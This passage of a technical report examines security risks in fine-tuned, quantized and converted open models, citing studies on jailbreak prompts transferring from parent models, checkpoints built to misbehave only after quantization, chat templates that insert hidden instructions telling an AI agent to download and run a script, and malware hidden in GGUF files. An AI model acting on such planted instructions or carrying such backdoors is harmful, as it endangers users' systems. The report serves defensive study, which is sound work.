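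The size of the risk is harder to judge, because the reported error rates include pictures that the models would have got wrong anyway. For the two versions of that ResNet-50, averaged over the fine-tuned models, transferred inputs led to wrong answers about 49% of the time on CIFAR-10, 68% on CIFAR-100, 28% on flowers and 45% on pets. Models fine-tuned from some other parents had rates near 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, which is what random guessing would produce, so they may just have been bad at the task.

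The comparison with an attacker who knows nothing about the target also favors the parent-based attacks. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed that attacker ten queries per picture, although they note that attacks without knowledge of the target usually need 1,000 to 100,000.

### Jailbreak prompts and unrelated parents

For language models, the best-known adversarial inputs are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreaks found on a public parent also work on private models built from it. They fine-tuned eight parents, most with 7 or 8 billion weights, on five datasets of general instructions, programming or mathematics. The simulated attacker had full access to the parent but none to the fine-tuned model.

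A prompt found by attacking a parent model may also work on a fine-tuned descendant for reasons other than inheritance. The descendant might be easy to jailbreak by any means, or the prompt might work on many unrelated models, as adversarial inputs often do. To rule out these explanations, a researcher has to attack the same descendant with prompts found in the same way on a different parent. Only the extra success of prompts from the descendant's own parent is evidence of inheritance. Arakelyan's study lacks this comparison because all its attacks came from the target's own parent or from another model built on that parent.

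Tan and colleagues found that prompts found on a parent model worked best on the models fine-tuned from it. The table uses some of their other results to show the size of the difference. It compares prompts found on each model's own parent with prompts found on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, which is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2. Each figure is an average over five fine-tuned models and 100 harmful requests.

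| Parent of the attacked models | Prompts from their own parent | Prompts from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 21.8% |

In the first row, both sets of prompts come from the target's own family. In the other seven, prompts from the target's own parent succeeded 21.5% of the time on average, compared with 9.2% for prompts from the Llama 2 family. The parent's prompts did better on every target except DeepSeek. Meta developed Llama 2 13B alongside the 7B model but trained it as a separate set of weights. Prompts from the 7B model almost never worked on it, which suggests that a shared developer and similar training are not enough for prompts to transfer. The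 comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the Llama 2 family prompts had to work on two source models at once.

Tan and colleagues' stronger attack succeeded 62.6% to 89.0% of the time when it used the right parent. Much of that success did not depend on inheritance, because the attack also succeeded more than 60% of the time in many pairings with the wrong parent. The right parent usually gave the best result, but prompts from Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. Keeping the parent's identity secret would therefore give only partial protection.

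Without a jailbreak, the fine-tuned models still refused nearly all the harmful requests, so the jailbreaks didn't work simply because fine-tuning had erased the models' safety training. The jailbreaks' success rate was the same or slightly higher on models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters than on fully fine-tuned ones. Further training on human feedback lowered the rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, and storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits changed it by at most 6 points in either direction.

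Shared internal features help explain why jailbreaks transfer, as they do for adversarial images. A simple classifier using only the internal features of Llama 2 7B predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned model that was not in the classifier's training data. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transfer more often between models with similar internal features. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers was enough to improve transfer, so common ancestry is not the only way models become similar in this respect. The same study found that unreliable judging of the answers can make transfer look much more common than it is. Tan and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether a jailbreak had succeeded, which reduces that risk but does not eliminate it.

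It is uncertain how far the results apply to current models. The newest of the eight parents, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024. The stronger attack also succeeded 52% to 64% of the time on models with 70 billion weights, but the researchers had fine-tuned those only with adapters, which leave the parent's weights unchanged.

### Inherited robustness and new weaknesses

A fine-tuned model can also inherit resistance to attack from its parent. Zhang, Sang and colleagues took an ImageNet parent whose pretraining included adversarial examples and fine-tuned it in the ordinary way. The resulting pets model classified 75.44% of altered pictures correctly, compared with 15.70% for one fine-tuned from an ordinary parent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on altered pictures rose from 1.34% to 66.10%, above the 57.33% of a model trained from scratch.

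The protection lowered ordinary accuracy slightly for recognising pets, from 89.78% to 86.02%, and much more for cars, from 81.25% to 61.87%. These tests used the weaker attack from the comparison with scratch-trained models, so some of the protection might disappear against a stronger one. Still, the builder got it by choosing a different parent, without changing the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also introduce weaknesses that the parent doesn't have. Cisco's *Fine Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* tested Llama 2 7B and three versions fine-tuned for specialist fields, and found the fine-tuned versions more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks as the original. Tan's models kept their refusals much better, so the damage evidently depends on how the builder fine-tunes. This damage also makes inheritance harder to measure, because a model that has lost some of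 its safety training will be easier to jailbreak with prompts from any source. The comparison with unrelated parents helps with this problem too.

Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, describes a new weakness that appeared in Foundation-Sec, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on cybersecurity text, even as the model seemed to improve. Fetterman had Foundation-Sec and Meta's assistant version of Llama classify scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering computers, as malicious or harmless. On a matched set of ordinary scripts, Foundation-Sec was 100% accurate and Llama was 95.3% accurate.

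Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts to look different but do the same thing, for example by using a command's standard abbreviation or changing its capitalisation. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts, and Llama missed none. The specialised training had apparently made Foundation-Sec's classifications depend on the usual spelling of certain commands. In the misses that Fetterman examined, signs that the script was malicious still appeared in the layers inherited from Llama, but later processing reversed their effect.

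The misses came from a few kinds of rewriting, most with only four examples each, so Fetterman treats them as leads for further testing, not as an estimate of how often attackers would succeed. The comparison is also not strictly between parent and child, because Foundation-Sec was built from the base version of Llama 3.1. Meta's assistant training could therefore account for some of Llama's advantage.

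Changing the instructions fixed some misses but added others. When Fetterman prompted Foundation-Sec to classify each script by its overall purpose, it detected all the abbreviated commands it had missed. But on 43 scripts with altered capitalization, its misses rose from 5 to 12.

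## Defects that appear when weights are quantized

Quantization can change a model's behaviour without further training, because it alters nearly every weight. At 8 bits the effects are usually small. At 4 bits and below, some copies lose abilities or refuse far fewer harmful requests than the original. An attacker can also publish a checkpoint that behaves well until someone quantizes it.

### How quantization works

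A quantizer divides the weights into small blocks, often of 32, and chooses a scale for each block. It divides every weight by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. When the model runs, the software multiplies the number by the scale to get an approximate weight:

q = round(w / s), and then ŵ = s × q

Here w is the original weight, s the scale, q the stored integer and ŵ the weight the model actually uses. Four bits allow 16 different integers. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes a simple GGUF format, Q4_0, that uses the integers from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, a scale of 0.1 lets the quantizer store it as 7. Other weights in that block might come out like this:

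| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored integer | Weight the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.44 | 4.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.46 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| −0.22 | −2.2 | −2 | −0.2 |

If quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, every weight from 0.35 up to 0.45 becomes 0.4, so two full-precision models with different weights can become the same quantized model. Rounding can also enlarge a difference. The weights 0.44 and 0.46 are 0.02 apart before rounding and 0.1 apart after it.

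Each extra bit roughly halves the step between neighbouring values. If the rounding errors are spread evenly over a step of size Δ, their variance is Δ²/12, so one more bit cuts the variance to about a quarter. Smaller blocks also reduce rounding error, because an unusually large weight then makes the scale coarser for fewer others. But smaller blocks need more scales, and a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" Q4_0 file stores about 4.5 bits per weight.

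Methods differ mainly in how they choose the scales and the rounding. The simplest, such as NF4 and LLM.int8(), apply a fixed rule to any model. The k-quant formats, such as Q4_K_M, are the most widely used in GGUF files. Their quantizer searches for the scales that give the smallest rounding error in each block. GPTQ and AWQ also use calibration data, a sample of text that is run through the model to measure which errors matter most. The choice of sample affects the result. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B predicted text best on average across ten languages when the calibration text was multilingual.

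### Accuracy, long inputs and less common languages

Kurt converted Llama 3.1 8B to 13 GGUF formats and ran the same five tests on each, covering mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. The table shows some of the results.

| Format | Reduction in file size | Average of five tests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | none | 69.5 | 77.6 |
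| Q8_0 | 47% | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| Q5_K_M | 64% | 69.4 | 78.5 |
| Q4_K_M | 69% | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Q3_K_M | 75% | 68.1 | 73.2 |
| Q3_K_S | 77% | 65.5 | 68.3 |

On these tests, a 4-bit copy scored nearly as well as the original at under a third of the size. At 3 bits the losses varied by task, with the smallest file losing 9.3 points in mathematics but less than one point in common-sense reasoning.

Quantization hurts performance more on long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Averaged over all tasks, the two 8-bit methods lost less than one point, while the 4-bit methods lost 1.8 (AWQ), 2.7 (GPTQ) and 6.9 (NF4). Losses were larger when the model had to find a fact in a long text, and they grew with the length of the text, reaching an average of 23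 points across models at 128,000 tokens.

The averages hide large differences between models. On a version of that search task in 26 languages, NF4, the default 4-bit method in some of the most popular software, lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen2.5 72B's by 0.6. A builder who had read only the Qwen result would have had no reason to expect Llama's loss.

Most studies find more damage outside English. In Mekala's search task, English lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points at 4 bits. With NF4, other widely used languages lost 14 points and less common ones 8.4. Small models seem to be worst affected:

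- Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found that 3-bit quantization of models with fewer than 4 billion weights harmed text prediction two to four times as much in other languages as in English.
- *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports changes in English from a 0.2% gain to a 5.4% loss on a knowledge test. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba, where guessing would give 10%, presumably because it often failed to produce a valid answer.
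- *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) covers 55 language pairs. Larger models mostly held up, but models with fewer than 10 billion weights got worse, and some lost the ability to translate certain languages into English at all.

It is less clear which languages are most at risk. Several of these studies single out languages with non-Latin scripts, but Mekala and colleagues found no consistent pattern by script. With NF4, languages written in the Latin alphabet did worse.

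### Refusals

People who quantize a model usually check that its answers are still good. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check would also catch a loss of safety. The study covered six models, each with up to 7 billion weights, and 45 quantized copies of them. It counted a copy as a hidden danger if its quality score did not fall by more than 2 points but its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points.

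| Format | Copies tested | Hidden dangers | Fall in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M to Q8_0 | 22 | 0 | – |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 16 to 62 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 12 to 68 |

The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. Its refusals fell by 68 points, while its quality score, which measures how closely answers match reference texts, rose by 8.5. Anyone who screened copies by the quality score alone would have preferred this copy to the original.

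Bit width doesn't explain these results, since Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all use about 4 bits. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for the cause in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and found that 4-bit quantization changed the safety behaviour of two of them in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the quantized Qwen2.5 3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

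Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had this effect. Some control models had the same rounding errors shuffled among the weights of each block, and others had random noise of equal size. Individual controls raised or lowered compliance by several points, but the average change was only about one point in Llama and less in Qwen. Applying half of the real rounding error to Llama reduced compliance by 5.8 points, although the model predicted text almost as well as before. Whether compliance rises or falls therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in a copy, and a check of how well the copy predicts text can miss the change.

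This may be why audits get different results even for the same model. The refusal rate of an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B fell 23 points in Kadadekar's study, while Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change. The studies also used different prompts, with direct harmful requests in one and jailbreaks in the other. Both found that Q4_K_M caused little trouble, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further safety checks. Neither study tested a model with more than about 7 billion weights.

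### Bias

The best evidence on larger and newer models comes from *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), which tested quantized copies of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. One task was to continue an article that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma in 63.4%. In every copy tested on this task that stored at least 4.0 bits per weight, the share stayed within 5 percentage points of the original model's. It fell by 25 to 54 points in copies with 2.8 bits or fewer.

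In 53% of its answers, Qwen's smallest copy, at 2.27 bits, did nothing but repeat the opening. Gemma's 2.22-bit copy kept writing but endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 points according to one AI judge and 5 according to another. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but both judges counted fewer rebuttals. This copy's scores on standard tests of refusal and multiple-choice bias changed much less, but those tests don't measure whether a model corrects a stereotype in its own writing.

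Ferrara also found that two files whose names indicated 3-bit weights actually stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, because the quantizer had kept some parts of the model at higher precision. A builder who read that "3-bit" copies kept their rebuttals, and then chose a file that really stored 3 bits per weight, would be relying on a result from less compressed models.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantization reduced fairness and safety overall, especially safety in languages other than English, but usually improved scores on one English test of stereotypes.

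### Behaviour that comes back

Quantization can also undo a repair. The clearest evidence concerns unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. In *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), 4-bit quantization brought the knowledge back with every gradient-based method tested. Some other methods appeared to survive, but only because they had removed so little, lowering accuracy on the material to be forgotten by an average of 1.6 points.

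*QUAIL* (2026) attributes the return of unlearned content to rounding. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.42, for example, quantization rounds both values to 0.4, which erases the edit. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that with two common unlearning methods, only 0.7% and 0.9% of the edited weights crossed a 4-bit rounding boundary.

Lost edits probably don't fully explain why forgotten knowledge returns after quantization. If each edit is a hundredth of a rounding step, about one weight in a hundred crosses a rounding boundary, but that weight then moves a full step, so the average change stays about the same. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) suggests that standard unlearning leaves the model at a point where small changes to the weights, such as rounding, can bring the knowledge back. A method that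 made the model less sensitive to small changes reduced the return of forgotten knowledge.

Quantization could partly undo other repairs in the same way, such as training that removed a bias or weakened a backdoor. These experiments tested only unlearning, but it would be sensible to retest such repairs after quantizing.

Something similar seems to have happened in a commercial product. The search company Perplexity fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 to discuss topics the Chinese model avoided, and called the result R1-1776. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, compared the model's 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including human rights and Taiwan, while the 16-bit version refused none. The 8-bit version said it could not answer when asked to explain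 Tiananmen Square in 1989, while the 16-bit version described the protests.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the quantized version, although developers had evaluated the unquantized one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

The case shows that refusals removed by fine-tuning can reappear in a quantized copy, but it involves only one model, and Rager and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The result is also surprising because 8-bit copies changed very little in the other studies. An 8-bit rounding step is about a sixteenth the size of a 4-bit one, so it should erase far fewer of Perplexity's edits.

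### Checkpoints that misbehave only after quantization

An attacker can exploit the difference between a model's full-precision and quantized versions. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) altered Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, so that unwanted behaviour was nearly absent at full precision but appeared after ordinary GGUF quantization. A volunteer unaware of the attack could convert such a checkpoint with the standard software and publish a harmful file.

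The researchers tried three behaviours: writing code with security flaws, mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers and refusing harmless requests. The table gives their results for Llama checkpoints altered to work with nine GGUF formats at once.

| Measure | Clean model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, nine quantized copies | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
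| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3% to 44.4% | 88.7 |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9% to 85.9% | 85.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1% to 31.7% | 30.1 |

The last column gives the gap for the format with the biggest difference. The smallest gaps were 55.6, 23.0 and 19.5 points, so the attack worked to some extent with every format. In a separate test on four small assistant models, altered checkpoints answered at most 15% of jailbreak requests at full precision and 75% to 94% after 4-bit quantization.

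At full precision, the altered Llama wrote safer code than the clean one, so a builder who compared the two would have chosen the altered model. General tests of the quantized file would have done little to reveal the defect. On a broad knowledge test, the altered model's Q4_K_M copy, which wrote insecure code, scored 64.8%, compared with 65.9% for the clean original.

Scanners that look for backdoors at full precision can also miss these attacks. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, point out that most of them search for unusual internal activity, which isn't there until someone quantizes the model. In one respect, though, these attacks are easier to catch than backdoors triggered by a secret phrase, because quantization itself is the trigger and the behaviour then appears in response to ordinary prompts. A tester who runs the quantized file and checks for the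 right kind of fault should see it.

A low-rank adapter can carry the same kind of attack. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an adapter whose harmful behaviour depends on the precision of the parent it runs on. Its weights looked statistically much like those of a harmless adapter. As a defence, the paper proposes testing the adapter with both the full-precision parent and the exact quantized parent that the builder will deploy.

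### Defences

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, so that many no longer round the way the attacker intended. Egashira and colleagues found that this worked against their attack, but the right amount differed between models. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 worked for Qwen2.5 3B, while Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001 and 0.001 noticeably harmed its abilities. They found these levels by testing several against a known attack, which an ordinary builder can't do.

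Yang and colleagues' method, QVec, is more targeted. It quantizes the model once, measures how far each weight moved and shifts the original weights a little in the opposite direction before quantizing again:

new w = w − α(ŵ − w)

With α = 0.3, a weight of 0.44 that had rounded down to 0.4 becomes 0.452 and rounds up to 0.5. A weight of 0.41 becomes 0.413 and still rounds to 0.4. The method mainly changes how weights near a rounding boundary are rounded. It suppressed the attacks in Yang's tests, but it does nothing about a backdoor that already works at full precision.

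*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, November 2026) compared several defences on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. QVec stopped most of the attacks, but at a fixed α of 0.3 it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 5 to 11 points. Random noise and QuantGuard, a method that adjusts which way each weight rounds, were about as effective and did less harm.

All three largely failed against a newer kind of attack. It succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 59% with noise, 66% with QVec and 69% with QuantGuard. Seo and colleagues' own method, ReQOR, reduced this to 0.3%, or to 7% in a version that needs much less memory. It gives each layer of the quantized model the same input at both precisions, using 50 harmless prompts, and finds the directions in which the outputs differ most. It then adds a correction:

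repaired output = quantized output + P(original output − quantized output)

where P keeps only the chosen directions. The correction takes the form of a low-rank adapter that runs beside the quantized model. On average, the full version increased memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes and the smaller one to 2.9.

ReQOR's results are the strongest so far, but Seo and colleagues did not test it on the GGUF k-quant formats used in Egashira's attack, or against an attacker who knows about the defence and designs around it. ReQOR needs the full-precision checkpoint, and noise and QVec must be applied before quantization, so someone who downloads only a finished GGUF file can't use any of these three defences.

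For now, a builder has to test the quantized file itself, even if the original checkpoint has already been tested. A good result for one 4-bit file may not hold for another, because two methods can round the same weights differently. When the insurer from the first section compares its own model with the exact file inside the app, its test prompts should include long letters and every language its customers use. It should compare overall rates, such as the share of harmful requests refused, because single answers change easily. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies with no significant change in their overall rate still gave a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts.

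## Errors and malicious additions in converted model files

A model can give wrong answers even if its converted file contains exactly the right weights, because it needs more than weights to run. When someone types a question, the chat template adds markers that show who is speaking, and the tokenizer splits the text into numbered tokens. The model then computes a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker.

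A GGUF file holds the tokenizer, chat template and settings as well as the weights, so whoever converts a model has to get all of them right.

| Part of the file | Example of a fault | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits numbers or spaces differently than in training | Wrong sums or incoherent text |
| Start marker | Missing, or added twice | Less accurate answers, gibberish or repetition |
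| End marker | The file names the wrong token | Stray marker text after an answer, or an answer that never ends |
| Chat template | Missing, simplified or taken from another model | Poor answers, gibberish or failed use of tools |
| Position settings | The model looks back over the wrong number of tokens | Usually nothing on short inputs, errors on long ones |
| Numerical operations | One step uses a different formula | Slightly worse or less varied answers, with no warning |
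| Other metadata | The software doesn't recognise the model's design | The file doesn't load |

A file that doesn't load does the least harm, since nobody can deploy it. Sun (2026) reports in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* that most GGUF files run on llama.cpp, an open-source engine that also powers the apps Ollama, LM Studio and Jan. If a file specifies a tokenizer rule that llama.cpp doesn't support, loading stops with an error, as users of Alibaba's Qwen2 reported in *error loading model*. If the file specifies no rule, llama.cpp prints a warning, which people running the model through an app may never see, and applies a default.

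Other faults are too small to notice in ordinary use. In the talk *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, Han discussed several that Unsloth had corrected. According to the talk's publisher, AI Engineer, one fix made Google's Gemma use the intended, approximate version of a function, and another increased the amount of preceding text that Microsoft's Phi-3 can use from 2,047 tokens to 2,048.

### A wrong sum in Llama 3

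Early GGUF copies of Llama 3, from April 2024, did not record which pre-tokenizer rule the model used, so llama.cpp applied its default. A pre-tokenizer cuts text into chunks before the tokenizer forms tokens, and no token may cross from one chunk to another. Llama 3's rule cuts long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 3333 becomes 333 and 3. Under a different rule, the same number might become 33 and 33, a split that rarely appeared in the model's training.

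Users began testing copies with the question "What is 3333+777?", to which the right answer is 4110. In *GGUF*, 3thn used it when asking whether a packager had used the broken tokenizer or the fixed one. In *Anyone experiences quality degrade for math question?*, a user got 11110 from a 6-bit copy, as if the model had added 7777 instead of 777, and wondered whether the quantization or the tokenizer was at fault.

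The more likely cause was that the user had left out the chat template. With the template, an 8-bit copy that still triggered the tokenizer warning answered 4110. The comparison is imperfect because the user had also switched copies and added a system prompt, and each result is a single answer. But the second answer shows that a file with the tokenizer fault can pass the popular test.

The tokenizer still needed fixing. *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (ggerganov, 2024) added a field to GGUF that names the pre-tokenizer, and made the warning for files without it more prominent. In *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, smcleod reported seeing the new warning, "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!", when loading one of these files. Updating llama.cpp did not add the missing field to existing files, so concedo pointed out in *May need reconversion*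 that all the Llama 3 copies might need converting again.

The same fault has since appeared in the conversion scripts for Microsoft's BitNet models. According to raphaelbgr, in *fix: add missing pre-tokenizer type for GPT-2 BPE models*, one script always writes "default" in the field and another omits it, and the resulting models produce degraded or incoherent text.

### A wrong marker in Phi-4

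The original release of Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, contained an error. The model ends its answers with one marker, but Microsoft's files specified a different one. Software that relied on those files therefore treated the real end marker as ordinary text. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison reports noticing stray markers at the ends of answers before learning the cause.

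Daniel and Michael (2025), in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, traced the problem and found a second one that affects fine-tuning. Training software pads short examples to a common length with a padding token, which it leaves out of the loss. Phi-4 used the same token for padding and for the end of a text, so the software could leave out the end marker too. A model that isn't trained to predict the end marker may generate text endlessly.

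A wrong setting in the parent model's files can cause a defect in the fine-tuned model's weights, and correcting the files later would not repair it.

Unsloth published corrected GGUF files, and Microsoft adopted the corrections. The developer of an "abliterated" Phi-4, a version altered to refuse fewer requests, applied them only after a user asked. The developer replied in *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes* that the fix was in place but not yet verified.

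### Repeated corrections to Gemma 4

Even a converter's maintainers can disagree about the right setting. *model: support gemma 4* (ngxson, 2026) added Google's Gemma 4 to llama.cpp on 2 April 2026. The converter configured llama.cpp not to add a start marker, because the chat template already supplies one. A reviewer objected that the setting matters for prompts sent without a template. ngxson replied that Hugging Face's software did not add the marker either, and the reviewer accepted this.

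A few days later, ggerganov (2026) reversed the setting in *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4* and made llama.cpp handle files that still had the old value. The right value depends on the model. Felladrin reported in *Set `add_bos_token` to `false`* that adding the start marker worsened the output of TinyMistral, a small model.

By 7 April, llama.cpp had seven follow-up patches for Gemma 4, including fixes to the tokenizer, template and start marker. pwilkin (2026) soon added another, called "Yet Another Tokenizer Fix", in *vocab: add gemma4 tokenizer tests, fix edge case*.

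One of the seven patches made llama.cpp read Gemma 4's setting for softcapping, which limits how large a token's score can get:

capped score = c × tanh(score / c)

Suppose the limit c is 30 and the two best tokens have scores of 30 and 20. Softcapping reduces these to 22.8 and 17.5. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores, so the first token should be about 214 times as likely as the second. Without softcapping, it would be about 22,000 times as likely. The tokens stay in the same order, so a test that always takes the top token would give the same answers with or without the fault. In normal use, where the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the fault would make the answers less varied.

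Corrections continued for at least three and a half months after llama.cpp first supported the model. On 18 July, danielhanchen (2026) added Google's updated chat template to one set of GGUF copies.

A model file that contains the right chat template may still run with a different one. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user found the full template inside a Gemma 4 GGUF file, but Hugging Face was sending Ollama a separate 159-byte version with places only for a system message, a user's message and the reply. A simple question might still work with this version, and someone who tested the same file directly in llama.cpp would not see the fault.

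### How often conversion changes a model's output

The most detailed counts of conversion faults are for ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, classified 200 resolved fault reports, 100 each from the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters. The conversion crashed in 112 of them (56%), and in 65 (33%) it produced a valid file whose model behaved wrongly.

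About three-quarters of the faults arose where the converter replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent, which isn't always an exact match. For example, PyTorch's operation for finding the largest value in each row becomes two operations in ONNX. Of the 65 wrong models, 30 came from problems with data types or operators and 13 from errors in the converter's algorithms, such as faulty optimisations.

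The 33% is a share of reported faults, not of all conversions. It probably understates the share of silent faults, because users notice a crash but have to compare outputs to find a model that is slightly wrong. Jajal and colleagues also converted models and compared the outputs before and after. Outputs differed for 20 of 1,605 real models from Hugging Face (1%) and for 320 of 3,544 artificial models (9%) built to exercise unusual combinations of operations. They counted differences as small as one ten-millionth, so some of these models might never give a user a different answer.

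Their survey of engineers suggests that many people don't look for such differences. Of the 54 who answered a question about ONNX problems, 32 had encountered some, most often crashes and performance differences. Sixteen explained how they dealt with them, and only five mentioned running tests.

Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual predictions. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that models kept almost the same accuracy after conversion to ONNX or Apple's CoreML. However, the numerical errors were larger with CoreML than with ONNX, and they differed greatly between models and frameworks.

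Sometimes one version of the converter has a bug. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) describes a developer whose model got worse when converted to a format for phones. A faulty function in TensorFlow 1.10 caused the problem, and upgrading to 1.11 fixed it.

The ONNX rates don't apply directly to GGUF. An ONNX file lists the model's operations, while a GGUF file mostly stores weights and settings and relies on llama.cpp for the operations. Faults in GGUF copies are therefore more likely to come from a wrong setting or from llama.cpp.

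### Malicious files in the Malspark scan

A chat template can add text that never appears in the chat window, so an attacker can use one to plant a backdoor without training anything. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes altered templates that insert the attacker's instructions only when a trigger phrase appears. Files with these templates passed the automated security scans on the largest site for sharing open models.

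Attackers have since used the method on real users. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day, according to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. All five contained files in the GGUF format, which 226,310 repositories on the site used, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

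In two of the models, the attacker had appended a Windows program to the file. A GGUF file records where its weights end, and llama.cpp ignores anything after that point, so the models ran normally. Their templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the program if the user ran it. The other three models came from a second account. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, their template inserted a fake instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

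The harm therefore came from the templates and the appended bytes, not from the weights. Loading the files did not cause it alone. A person or an agent still had to run a command, and nobody knows how many did. Düzgün's title mentions victims, but the figure is a count of downloads, and one person can download a file several times.

The first attacker also uploaded both files with clean templates and replaced the templates two to four days later. Anyone who checked them only on the first day would have found nothing wrong.

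Reports differ on whether the files are still available, mainly because they describe different days. Düzgün listed all five as online on 27 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but that an exact copy of one malicious file was still on Ollama's site that day, with 173 downloads. A later article, ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), gives only the 27 November status.

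The scan found only five malicious repositories among more than three million, but it could not detect hidden behaviour in weights, such as the backdoors trained into them in the earlier experiments. According to ThreatRoundup, it examined 572,184 chat templates and looked for extra bytes without running any model. Malspark's tool for cleaning infected files leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not remove such a backdoor either.

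The count also leaves out malware that Hugging Face had already removed. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that, in an earlier campaign, attackers posted 31 repositories presented as small Qwen2 models, which were downloaded more than 32,000 times. These relied on code supplied with the model, which some users allow to run automatically. The most downloaded repository contained no model. After Hugging Face removed the first group, 19 more appeared within days.

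### Unofficial copies and recalls

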